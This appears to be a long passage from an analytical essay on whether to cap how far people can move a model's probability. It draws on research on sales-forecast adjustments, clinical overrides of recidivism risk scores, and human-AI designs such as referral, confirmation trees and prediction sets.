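The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared statistical prediction with clinical judgment, gave the standard example of a case that calls for a large adjustment. A model gives a probability of 0.84 that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Learning that he has just broken his leg calls for a large reduction in that probability.

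A probability of 0.84 that a man will go to the cinema means odds of 5.25. Suppose a newly broken leg is 100 times as common among men who stay at home as among men who go (an invented figure). Learning that he has one then lowers both the odds and the probability to about 0.05. A ten-point limit stops anyone from going below 0.74, as if broken legs were less than twice as common among men who stay at home. If the threshold is 0.50, the system still predicts that he will go. When he stays at home, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome is 0.71 for the model alone, 0.55 with the limited adjustment, and less than 0.01 with a probability of 0.05.

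A limit on the odds has the same problem. The broken leg would count in full only if K were 100, and then anyone with a hunch could move a probability from 0.50 to 0.99.

The example is persuasive partly because the leg really is broken. Suppose that whenever a judge finds a fact that looks decisive, they move the probability from 0.84 as far towards 0.05 as the rules allow. Sometimes the fact is genuine and 0.05 is the right figure, but sometimes it is a false alarm and 0.84 was right. The table shows the effect on the expected squared gap.

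| | No limit (moves to 0.05) | Limit of ten points (moves to 0.74) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement when the fact is genuine | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Damage when it is a false alarm | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Share of genuine facts needed to break even | 50% | 6% |

Without a limit, the judge improves on the model only if more than half of these discoveries are genuine, whereas with the limit about one in 16 is enough. Once about 56% are genuine, the judge does better without the limit.

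A more careful judge would allow for their own mistakes. If half of such facts are false alarms, the right probability is about 0.45, and a judge who chooses it will be more accurate than either the model or an adjustment held to the limit. So the case for a tight limit depends on people overreacting to what they find. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing tight and loose limits on probabilities. The best evidence comes from studies of sales forecasts and of scores for the risk of reoffending, none of which capped the size of people's changes.

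### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Planners who forecast demand for companies often have information that their software lacks, such as the date of a coming sales promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where planners adjusted the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. The larger adjustments tended to improve it more, and the smaller ones often made the forecasts worse.

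*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same companies, reports that planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. At the companies other than the fourth, a retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because they take courage to make. If a big change goes wrong, senior managers may want to know why, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information about something the software has ignored. Planners often have weaker reasons for small changes. Some seemed to tweak forecasts just to show that they were doing their job, and others hedged with a small change when they weren't sure of their information. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come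 up early, then accept the later ones with little scrutiny as they get tired.

If that explanation is right, a limit on size would leave the small tweaks alone and cut back the changes that planners had good reasons for. But part of the pattern arises because a small change can't improve a forecast much, even when it is well founded. The explanation also depends on planners having something to lose. The lie-detection judges with full override had no private information and only a small bonus at stake, and their large changes were worthless.

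Direction also mattered, as downward changes helped much more than upward ones. In the three companies, more than a third of upward changes went the wrong way. For example, a planner might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650 when sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, and found no sign that planners had simply misjudged the timing of promotions. They calculate that if planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their changes would have reduced the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend banning upward changes at most companies, and a rule chosen after seeing the results will look better than it would in future use. Still, in these companies a limit on direction would have prevented much of the damage and still allowed the large downward corrections.

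At the retailer, upward changes more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. The planners were often estimating how much stock would keep the shop from running out, which is more than it expects to sell. A caseworker could make the same mistake by raising a family's estimated risk from 0.20 to 0.50 because missing a child in danger would be terrible. The severity of that outcome is a reason to lower the decision threshold, but it isn't evidence that the child is in more danger.

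### When software refuses small changes

If small changes are mostly useless, a company might forbid them. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested such a rule in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, with 130 business students in Sydney who forecast a product's sales for 41 months. The rule set a minimum size for changes rather than a maximum, and it applied to units sold, not to probabilities.

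Nine of the months had a sales promotion, which the software's forecast ignored. The students saw a notice of each promotion and the estimated effects of similar past promotions. In seven other months they saw rumours or managers' hunches, and in the remaining 25 they saw no special news. One group could change the forecasts freely. For another group, the software accepted only changes of more than 31 or 51 units, depending on how erratic the product's sales were.

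The next table shows the share of forecasts each group changed and the average percentage error, measured against underlying demand before random noise. The shares for the group with the minimum are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of month | Changed, no rule | Changed, with minimum | Error, software alone | Error, no rule | Error, with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special news | 21% | 15% | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% |
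| Rumour | 51% | 39% | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% |
| Promotion | 76% | 61% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| All months | 38% | 29% | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% |

The minimum reduced needless changes, but it also discouraged useful ones in the promotion months. The changes people did make were larger, averaging 31% of the forecast, compared with 23% in the group without a rule. Overall, the minimum made accuracy significantly worse.

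The software refused about 169 small changes, and in about 90 of those cases the student then submitted a larger one. In the promotion months, about 25 of 34 such changes improved the forecast, because it usually needed a large change. In the other months, only about 8 of 56 did. Large changes are therefore not informative in themselves. In the companies, they often reflected something the planner knew, but in the experiment they could just mean that the student was trying to get around the rule.

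In the promotion months, the results did fit the argument against a tight limit. The group without a rule reduced the software's error from 30.2% to 22.7%. Suppose a company had capped changes at 10% of the forecast, and the software's forecast was too low in every promotion month. Even if everyone had raised the forecast by the full 10% every time, the error would have fallen only to about 23%. The students without a rule did about as well using their own imperfect judgment.

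In the other months, the students made the forecasts worse. If they had been allowed to change the forecasts only in promotion months, and had made the same changes in those months, their average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than with either the software alone or free adjustment. The students had useful information in some months, but they also changed the forecasts in others.

A third group received advice on when to adjust, but their average error was 23.4%, the same as with no rule. The software warned them whenever they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, and they went ahead more than 77% of the time. When they left the forecast for a promotion month unchanged, the software advised them to consider changing it, and they changed it in 48% of cases. The students had no money at stake, and professional planners might take such advice more seriously.

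### What a risk score leaves out

Unlike planners, who soon find out how much their company sold, a psychologist who judges whether a man will commit another sexual offence may never learn the answer. The argument for private information also has strong intuitive appeal here, because the scores use only a few facts.

*Actuarial Risk Assessment Models* (Sreenivasan, Kirkish and colleagues, 2000) describes a patient who has a delusion that red-haired women want to harm him and has tried to attack one on a bus. A clinician would see the delusion as an obvious danger, but a widely used score for violence doesn't include delusions. The paper also scores the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer on a four-item scale for sexual reoffending. It counts him as over 25 with no earlier convictions for sex offences, which gives him only two points, corresponding to a 14.2% chance of reoffending within five years.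 (He had in fact been convicted in 1989 of sexually assaulting a boy, so his true score would have been higher.) A limit of ten percentage points would have let an evaluator raise the 14.2% to at most 24.2%.

Nobody would want to release Dahmer because of that score, but critics can always find a notorious case that a score gets wrong. To know whether clinicians should overrule the score, we also need the cases in which they saw something alarming and nothing happened. *Contextualized Risk Assessment in Clinical Practice* (Jackson, 2004) describes a natural experiment that provides such cases. After a 1966 US Supreme Court decision, New York moved 967 patients from maximum security to ordinary hospitals, although clinicians had considered them too dangerous to leave. Only about 20% were violent afterwards.

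Skeem and Monahan explain in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011) that a statistical instrument will never include a factor that hardly ever occurs, however much it matters when it does. For this reason, the developers of some instruments advise having a professional review the score. Skeem and Monahan add that clinicians may see "rare" factors too often, which is the false-alarm problem from the broken-leg example.

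### When professionals override the score

Static-99 is a common tool for estimating whether a man who has committed a sexual offence will commit another. It scores ten facts, such as earlier sex offences and whether any victim was a stranger, and sorts men into four risk groups. *Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (Storey et al., 2012) compared clinicians' original scores for 100 men with their final ratings. The clinicians overrode the score in 30 cases, raising the risk rating in 17 and lowering it in 13.

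The final ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original scores did. Each step up in risk group was associated with a reoffending rate 1.87 times as high before the overrides and 1.62 times as high afterwards. Only 18 of the men came to the attention of the police for a new sexual offence, so the difference could be due to chance.

Larger studies point the same way. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, reviews them and advises evaluators never to override the result of a risk scale. The main ones changed risk levels rather than probabilities and set no limit on the size of a change:

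- Wormith and colleagues (2012) studied a general risk tool with more than 24,000 people whose offences were not sexual and more than 1,900 whose offences were. Overrides made predictions of general, violent and sexual reoffending worse in both groups.
- Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found similar results for young offenders, with the greatest loss of accuracy in predictions of sexual reoffending.
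- Guay and Parent (2018) studied staff who had learned about this research and had instructions to use overrides sparingly, for example in no more than 5% of cases. The overrides still reduced accuracy.
- Duwe and Rocque (2018) followed 441 people released from Minnesota prisons. A statistical tool's risk levels were strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences. The levels chosen by a committee, which included the prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist, had little or no relation to them.

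The committee had other information besides the tool's results, so more information doesn't guarantee better predictions. One reason is that a new fact often repeats what the score already includes. Helmus gives the example of an evaluator who raises a man's risk because he has had more victims than his convictions show. Men convicted of sexual offences typically report two to ten times as many victims as their records suggest, so this doesn't set him apart from the men on whom researchers tested the scale. In research for one such scale, the number of separate occasions on which courts had sentenced a man predicted reoffending slightly better than his number of convictions did. Nobody had tested whether counting victims would improve on the scales' predictions.

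Evaluators also tend to err towards suspicion, the opposite of the lie-detection judges' truth bias. In most of the studies that Helmus reviews, they raised the estimated risk far more often than they lowered it. Wormith and colleagues found tentative signs that the downward overrides had some merit, which resembles the pattern in the sales forecasts. A limit that allowed larger changes downward than upward might therefore suit this field, though there were too few downward overrides to support a firm conclusion.

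Evaluators rarely agree on when an override is justified. In one study, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none. A file probably doesn't contain a fact decisive enough to justify an override if two evaluators who have both read it can't agree that it does.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that professionals can tell which cases call for a change. It is less informative about whether their largest changes are worse than their small ones, because the studies mostly judged all overrides together. The Quebec research on offender assessments suggests that many overrides occur when a score is right next to a cut-off, so a few excellent large corrections could be hidden among many poor small ones.

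Even Helmus allows exceptions in the overall assessment, though not in the score. They include a man who tells the evaluator that he plans to reoffend and a man with a severe mobility impairment, which closely resembles Meehl's broken-leg case.

### A narrow range that its authors gave up

In *Violence Prediction Scheme*, a guide to assessing dangerous men, Webster, Harris and colleagues (1994) stressed the need to combine statistical and clinical judgment. According to Jackson, they suggested that clinicians might adjust the statistical estimate within a narrow range in compelling circumstances.

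By 1998, four of the five authors had changed their minds and were arguing that statistical methods should replace clinical judgment altogether, because the methods were too good and the judgment too poor to risk mixing them. That is a reason to forbid adjustments of any size, but it isn't evidence that small adjustments had done harm. A narrow range would have kept any harm small.

The original rule also allowed adjustments only in compelling circumstances and kept them small, even though compelling circumstances are the ones most likely to justify a large change. A clinician who learned that a patient had become paralysed would have had to meet that demanding condition and could then have moved the estimate only slightly.

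### Judgment with a checklist

Other researchers defend a larger role for clinicians. In structured professional judgment, an evaluator reviews a fixed list of risk factors and then judges the person's overall risk as low, moderate or high. The evaluator may give one factor as much weight as seems right for the case. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* lists several arguments for this approach, including doubts about applying group statistics to individuals and the value of identifying what could reduce a person's risk.

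The first of these arguments is weak. Skeem and Monahan answer it with an example from Meehl and a colleague, in which a prisoner has to play Russian roulette and may choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. The second argument is better, but it is about treatment. A list of problems that a patient could work on may be useful even if it doesn't improve the prediction.

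*Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (2003) also provides direct evidence that such judgments can predict violence. Two trained raters used the files of 100 patients who had left hospital after courts found them not guilty because of a mental disorder. They scored each patient from 0 to 2 on each of 20 factors, then made an overall judgment. The overall judgments had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the kind of violence. Adding them to a statistical model that already contained the numerical scores significantly improved its predictions.

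So the raters noticed something the scores missed. They also agreed with each other much more than people who override scores usually do. They gave the same overall rating to 35 of the 50 patients they both assessed, and never differed by more than one level.

However, the study was small, and only 22 patients were violent. The numerical scores predicted violence less well than in some earlier research on the same checklist, so they were easier to improve on. The raters were also working for a research project, so they didn't have to answer to a court, or to the press if a patient they rated low risk attacked someone. Skeem and Monahan note that other researchers dispute whether structured judgments generally add anything to scores. Helmus reports that accuracy varies more when evaluators give an overall opinion than when they use the total score.

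The raters also considered the same 20 factors for everybody before reaching a judgment, rather than starting from a model's probability and deciding how far to move it. The results therefore support giving clinicians a structured task, but they don't show that clinicians should be free to make large changes to a calibrated probability.

### An exception for hard facts

A person may know about a sales promotion or a hidden victim count when a model does not. A promotion has a large effect that the software has not accounted for, and the planner can look up what happened last time and soon learn from the sales figures whether the change was right. The victim count, however, may add almost nothing to the score, and the evaluator will probably never learn whether it did.

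Research on expertise supports the same distinction. Helmus cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that we can expect experts to beat statistical rules only where events follow regular patterns and the experts get plenty of practice and prompt feedback. Weather forecasters have these advantages, and Scurich and Krauss (2013) note in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* that human adjustments make weather forecasts more accurate.

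A large change is most likely to be right when it rests on a specific fact that the model lacks, that doesn't overlap much with the model's inputs, and that would be strong evidence in almost any case. It also helps if somebody else can check the fact. One compromise would be to keep the limit for ordinary cases but let people exceed it if they document such a fact. For example, a border officer who has only a bad feeling about a traveller could move the probability by up to ten points, while an officer with a hotel's written confirmation of the traveller's booking could move it much further.

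There is some evidence that asking for reasons helps. Goodwin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which forecasters who had to give a reason for every change made significantly fewer unnecessary changes, but were no less willing to make useful ones. This was a better result than either the minimum or the warnings produced.

But a requirement to give reasons can become a formality. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Courts don't always insist on reasons either. In appeals over the detention of sexual offenders who had finished their sentences, Scurich and Krauss found that experts almost always adjusted the statistical estimate, and always upward. In their own experiment, mock jurors were more likely to detain a man when an expert raised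 his estimated risk without giving a reason, but lowering the estimate made no difference.

People will also use an exception too often if it is easy to claim. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a fact as strong as the broken leg, that staff find them all, and that each claim moves the probability from 0.84 to 0.05. If staff also make five false claims, the Brier score improves by about 0.003, but if they make 90, it worsens by about 0.05. Under a ten-point limit, uninformed shifts could be expected to worsen it by at most a fifth as much. The clinicians in the Static-99 study overrode 30% of the scores, and decisive facts are surely much rarer than that.

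An agency can make false claims less likely by listing the facts that justify a large adjustment. North Carolina's child protection manual already does this for upward adjustments, with four conditions that require a high rating. If a listed fact proves common, the agency should move it into the model, because there will be enough past cases to estimate its effect. The list is for facts that are easy to foresee but too rare to estimate from past cases.

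No list of exceptions will cover everything, so people also need a way to claim an unforeseen one, ideally with a second person who checks the fact behind the claim and can reject it. The reviewer should ask whether the fact is true, whether the model already takes it into account, and how much more common it is among positive cases than negative ones. A true fact can still be weak evidence, and an adjustment beyond the limit needn't go all the way to 0 or 1.

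The agency can then compare three probabilities for each exception: the model's own, the final one, and what the final one would have been if held to the limit. If the final probabilities don't have the lowest Brier score, the exceptions are making the forecasts less accurate. It may take years to find this out if exceptions are rare. The agency should also report exceptions separately, because people can fully override the model in these cases, and good results under the limit could hide bad results from the exceptions.

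A documented exception answers most of the objection to a tight limit when a second person can check the fact behind the adjustment. It doesn't help an experienced officer who is right about a traveller but can't explain why. The limit will block some good adjustments of that kind, but the record of unexplained overrides in risk assessment suggests it will block more bad ones.

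## Other ways to restrict human influence

A documented exception loosens the limit for a few cases. Instead of using a limit, a designer could scale down people's changes, use a formula to combine their judgment with the model's probability, show them only some cases, require two people to agree to overrule the model, or give them a short list of labels to choose from.

### Scaling down every shift

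Under shrinking, people may move the probability as far as they like, but the system keeps only a fraction w of each shift. If w is 0.30 and someone raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.80, the result is 0.52.

Past cases show what the fraction should be. As before, s is the shift and e is the model's error. Replacing s with ws in the earlier formula gives

change in Brier score = w² × mean of s² − 2w × mean of (s × e)

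This is lowest when

w = mean of (s × e) / mean of s²

Any fraction between zero and twice the best fraction improves on the model alone, so a rough estimate is good enough. If the shifts carry no information, the best fraction is zero and the model's probability stays unchanged.

Suppose again that a calibrated model gave all 148 patients in Alur and colleagues' chest X-ray study a probability of 0.72, and that radiologist 1 moved it to 0 for the 35 patients he or she cleared and to 1 for the rest. Accepting those shifts in full would worsen the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.277. The best fraction of each shift to accept is 0.30, which puts the cleared patients at 0.50 and the others at 0.80, and improves the score to 0.187. Limiting each shift to ten points instead would give a score of 0.191. With so few patients, the true best fraction could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.46, but any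 fraction in that range would probably score better than the model alone.

Whether scaling works better than a limit depends on how much of a large shift is justified. Suppose two offices each handled 1,000 cases, and staff in each moved the probability by 5 points in 800 cases and by 40 points in the other 200. In office A, the small shifts were the right size on average, but the large ones should have been 10 points. In office B, the small shifts were worthless, and the large ones should have been 20 points. The table shows the change in the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements.

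| Treatment of the shifts | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept in full | +0.0140 | +0.0020 |
| Keep the best fraction (0.29 in A, 0.47 in B) | −0.0029 | −0.0075 |
| Limit of ten points | −0.0040 | −0.0040 |

The limit works better in office A because it leaves the good small shifts unchanged and cuts the large ones to the right size. A single fraction shrinks every shift in the same proportion, so it reduces a justified 5-point shift to 1.5 points. The fraction works better in office B because only the large shifts there contain useful information. Even the best limit for that office, 20 points, would improve the score by only 0.0060.

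The sales planners whose large changes helped most were more like office B. The lie-detection judges with full override resembled neither office, and the best fraction of their changes to keep would probably have been close to zero. No published experiment seems to have scaled people's changes to a probability, so we don't know how people would react. Someone who learns that the system keeps 30% of each change could ask for 33 points to get about 10, and the fraction would then be out of date.

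Shrinking people's adjustments protects against overreaction on average, but a single extreme answer can still change the probability a lot. With a fraction of 0.30, a person who answers 0 moves a probability of 0.90 to 0.63.

### Merging two independent judgments

In a formula combination, the person never touches the model's probability. They judge the case without seeing it, and a rule merges the two judgments. Kerrigan and colleagues used Bayes' rule, with the person's past record determining how much their label counts. For two classes, the odds change by the likelihood ratio of the person's answer, which for "deceptive" is

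share of liars they call deceptive / share of honest people they call deceptive

The people who judged statements without the detector called 24% of the liars and 22% of the honest writers deceptive. Their judgment that a statement is deceptive therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and would raise the Stansted traveller's probability only from 0.42 to 0.44. A judge who was right about 70% of liars and 70% of honest people would have a ratio of 2.3 and could raise it to 0.63.

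The formula works like a limit on how far each person can move the odds, set by that person's record. The 70% judge can change the label only when the model's probability is between 0.30 and 0.70. The best fixed limit for such a judge, 20 points, would allow changes in the same range.

Five years ago, Kerrigan and colleagues got good results on image recognition. On deliberately distorted photographs in 16 categories, people mislabeled 9.99% and the model 11.1%, but the combination mislabeled only 6.62%. In one case, the person labeled a bear as a dog, but the calibrated model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the combination still gave it 0.74. The model's confidence is essential here because a weighted vote between just two labels can never be more accurate than the better voter.

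As few as ten images with known answers were enough to fit the formula, partly because it started from the assumption that the person was about as accurate as the model had been in training. Another version needed more human labels but no correct answers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that other combination methods, including one for medical diagnosis from 2025, need complex weights and a lot of training data.

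The weak point is the assumption that, once we know the true answer, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This was roughly true of the images. But if a vague statement looks deceptive to both the reader and the detector, the formula counts the vagueness twice. It also treats a judgment of "deceptive" the same whether it rests on a traveller's ticket or a hunch, unless the person can report how sure they are and the formula has been fitted to how reliable those reports are.

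### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Referral uses two thresholds, and people decide only the cases between them. Muric and Minton choose the pair of thresholds that gives the best results for a given amount of human work.

For the earlier 1,000 cases, thresholds of 0.40 and 0.60 would send people the 400 near cases. A judge who is right 65% of the time would bring overall accuracy to 74%, the same as under a ten-point limit, because the judge can change the same labels. But the judge would read 400 cases instead of 1,000.

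Referral prevents the judge from changing the model's confident decisions but sets no limit on changes to its uncertain ones. The two designs also affect the probabilities differently. If the judge answers each referred case with 0 or 1, the Brier score worsens from 0.195 to 0.236, whereas moving every case by ten points towards the judge's opinion would improve it to 0.182. This difference matters to an agency that ranks cases by risk, but not to one that only needs a label.

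Muric and Minton's figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers never make mistakes. One such reviewer would raise accuracy in the 1,000 cases to 88%. In their simulations, results kept improving as people reviewed more cases, but the gains got smaller. For their own record-matching system, they estimate that reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs would give an F1 score above 0.985. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives found; 1 is perfect.) They had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated this score from the model's own probabilities instead of testing it.

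Their framework also shows that the best cases to refer to people are not always those with probabilities near the middle of the scale. The threshold that maximises F1 is half the F1 score it achieves, so it can never be above 0.50. An agency that wants to maximise F1 would refer cases with lower probabilities.

Referral helps only if people are more accurate than the model where the model is unsure. In the lie-detection experiment they were slightly less accurate there, so referring the uncertain statements would have reduced accuracy. An algorithm can also use data on how well people do a task to decide how much of it to give them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) did this for assigning patients to appointments. It first measured how well people did the job, in a study with 800 participants, and then used the results to divide each task between the person and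 the algorithm.

### Requiring two people to overrule the model

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. The model's label therefore stands unless two people reject it.

Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the model. If everyone's mistakes are independent, Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of the tree simplifies to

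h² + 2hm(1 − h)

The tree beats the model alone when

m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right side is the chance that two people who agree are right. For people who are right 65% of the time, it is 78%. With a model that is right 70% of the time, the tree is right 74% of the time and needs an average of 1.44 human judgments per case. For people who guess, the right side is 50%, so the tree makes any useful model worse. If the judges guessed and the model had the lie detector's accuracy of 69%, the tree would be right about 60% of the time, which is better than the 51% under full override but well below the 67% under the ten-point limit.

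Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of judgments about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. Compared with a majority vote of three people, it was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the model alone in all six sets. In five of them, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the model's, which makes a second opinion less useful.

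*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports an extreme case of shared mistakes. Fifteen experts predicted the results of A/B tests, which are experiments comparing two versions of something. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. They agreed so often that together they were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. A tiebreaker from that group would usually have repeated the first expert's mistake.

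The tree looks better when compared with ordinary AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The next table shows how often each method reached the right answer after a person and the AI disagreed.

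| When person and AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Right with AI advice | Right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice usually stuck to their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers, who had no first answer to defend, let more of the AI's mistakes through but also confirmed more of its correct answers. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

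One of the ten sets consisted of real and fake hotel reviews, which people judged correctly 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With those figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%. People who saw the AI's verdict with some kinds of explanation did better than the tree, and anyone who accepted every verdict would have done better still.

The tree's main drawback is that it needs a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation can make the tree more accurate by using its best people as tiebreakers. When the first judge was among the weakest third, a tiebreaker from the strongest third made the tree 17 points more accurate than AI advice, while one from the weakest third made it about a point less accurate. These figures come from pairing judgments that people had already made. Tiebreakers who know that a colleague and the AI have disagreed might behave differently.

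### Choosing from a short list

When there are more than two possible labels, the person can be required to choose from a list of plausible ones, called a prediction set. To build it, the designer looks at the probabilities that the model gave to the correct labels in past cases and picks a cut-off that, say, 95% of them reach. In a new case, the list includes every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. The correct label will be missing about 5% of the time, and the person is certain to be wrong in those cases. A lower cut-off makes this rarer but leaves more labels on the list that the person could confuse.

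Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people and images in 16 categories. The model alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. One version forced people to choose from the list, while another let them pick "Other" and name any label. The strict version was more accurate at every competitive cut-off. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains this result by noting that, in the lenient version, there were more cases where the right label was on the list and people still got the answer wrong than cases where it was missing and people found it.

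A list also doesn't show which label the model gave the highest probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers a person who treats all the listed labels as equally likely. If the list has three labels including the right one, that person is right a third of the time, even if the model gave the right label a probability of 0.90.

When there are only two possible labels, a prediction set is equivalent to referral, because a set with one label decides the case and a set with both lets the person choose. So the evidence for prediction sets applies only indirectly to a lie detector.

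*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing limits of different widths. In its game, 1,600 people fought a forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI scored every square from 0 to 1, and people could choose only squares that scored within a set distance of the best one, though a small random boost could affect which squares qualified. At a distance of 0 they mostly had to follow the AI, and at 1 they could choose any burning square.

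At the best distance, people did 29.65% better on average than people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI. Distances of 0.08 to 0.12 produced a statistically significant improvement over both. The gain over the AI is small and comes from one simple game, but it shows that people can improve on a stronger AI's results when they choose only among options that the AI rates nearly as highly as its top option.

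The researchers also devised a method to find the best distance without trying every value equally often. It tests widely spaced distances, drops those that do much worse than the best so far, and then tests more closely spaced ones around the rest. A designer could search for the best limit on probabilities in the same way if the true outcomes arrive soon enough.

### What a designer needs to know

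The next table applies the designs to the same 1,000 cases, first with judges who are right 65% of the time and then with judges who guess. The tree uses two judges, and the other designs use one. The table assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent and that the two designs that learn from past cases have already learned how accurate these judges are.

| Design | Human judgments | Accuracy, 65% judges | Accuracy, guessing judges |
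|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Limit of ten points | 1,000 | 74% | 68% |
| Shrinking by the best fraction | 1,000 | 74% | 70% |
| Formula combination | 1,000 | 74% | 70% |
| Referral from 0.40 to 0.60 | 400 | 74% | 68% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | about 1,440 or 1,500 | 74% | 60% |

When the judges are decent, the designs are about equally accurate, and referral needs the least human review. Their accuracy differs much more when the judges are poor, or when the model's probabilities are a bad guide to where it makes mistakes.

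A designer first has to find out where the model errs. If it is mostly wrong when it is unsure, referral sends people the right cases. If it is often confidently wrong, people won't see those mistakes under referral, and under a limit they will see them but be unable to correct the labels. Recalibration may help. If it doesn't, the tree is the only one of these designs that always lets people overturn a confident label.

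The designer also needs to know where people know more than the model, and whether they all share that knowledge. The tree works badly for information that only one person has. If three in ten readers would notice the Stansted mistake, the chance that two readers both notice it is only 9%. An officer who has seen a traveller's ticket would have to show it to the tiebreaker. A limit with documented exceptions is a better choice for facts like that.

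Shrinking and formula combination depend most on past judgments, since neither can work without some record of how well people have done. The record also has to match the way people will work. Judgments people made without seeing the model suit the formula, while shrinking needs records of how far people moved the model's probability. An agency with neither kind of record could start with a narrow limit and ask staff to write down their own verdicts before they see the model's probability. Once it knows enough outcomes, it can use those verdicts to test the formula and the tree, and the recorded shifts to check whether keeping only a fraction of each shift would do better than the limit.

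## How to compare the design with the model alone

An agency that tries out a limit will want to know whether its staff improved the model's decisions. Comparing the results with those of people working alone, or of people who could fully override the model, can wrongly suggest that they did. In the lie-detection experiment, judges with a ten-point limit did much better than both of those groups but slightly worse than the detector alone.

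The design may beat people alone only because the model is good, and it may beat full override only because the limit kept people from doing damage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's advice and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the AI's stated confidence matched its correctness, compared with 2 points where it did not. That is a good reason to show people well-calibrated confidence, but the AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study were right on about 26%. If the main participants started near that level, a gain of 20 points would leave them below the AI's overall score.

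### Comparisons that test the human contribution

The next table lists four comparisons that are harder to pass, with the explanation that each one rules out.

| Compare the limited system with | If the limited system wins, this can't be the explanation |
|---|---|
| The model alone on the same cases | The model did all the work, or the cases were easy |
| The model with its threshold moved | People only made the system more trusting or more suspicious |
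| The same shifts, shuffled between similar cases | People followed a general habit and noticed nothing about individual cases |
| Shifts of a fixed size in a random direction | The shifts were noise |

The model has to run on exactly the cases that people judged, because its accuracy depends on the mix of clear and borderline ones.

Courts and banks can't simply check a model's predictions against what happened, because their own decisions affect which outcomes they see. A bank, for example, never learns whether a borrower it turned down would have repaid. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) offers a method for studies that randomly assign which cases come with an AI recommendation and leave the final decision to a person. The method compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Applied to a human judge's decisions, it showed that replacing the judge with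 a risk score or a large language model would have made the classifications worse. The model alone is the right standard for comparison even where it performs worse than the person.

Moving the model's threshold matters when people mostly push in one direction. The lie-detection judges whose adjustments were limited correctly cleared 74% of honest writers and caught 60% of liars. With a higher threshold, the detector alone could also have cleared 74% of honest writers. It would then have caught about 62% of liars, if its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, which fits its AUC. So there is no sign that the judges achieved anything that a higher threshold could not have.

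*Auditing for Human Expertise* provides a procedure for the shuffled comparison. The analyst pairs cases with similar model inputs, tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two human judgments, and calculates the average squared error. The analyst then repeats the coin tosses and the calculation, say 1,000 times. If only 20 of the shuffled versions have an error as low as that of the original judgments, people probably noticed something the model doesn't account for. When adjustments are limited, it makes sense to swap the shifts rather than the final probabilities, so that the swapped results stay within the limit.

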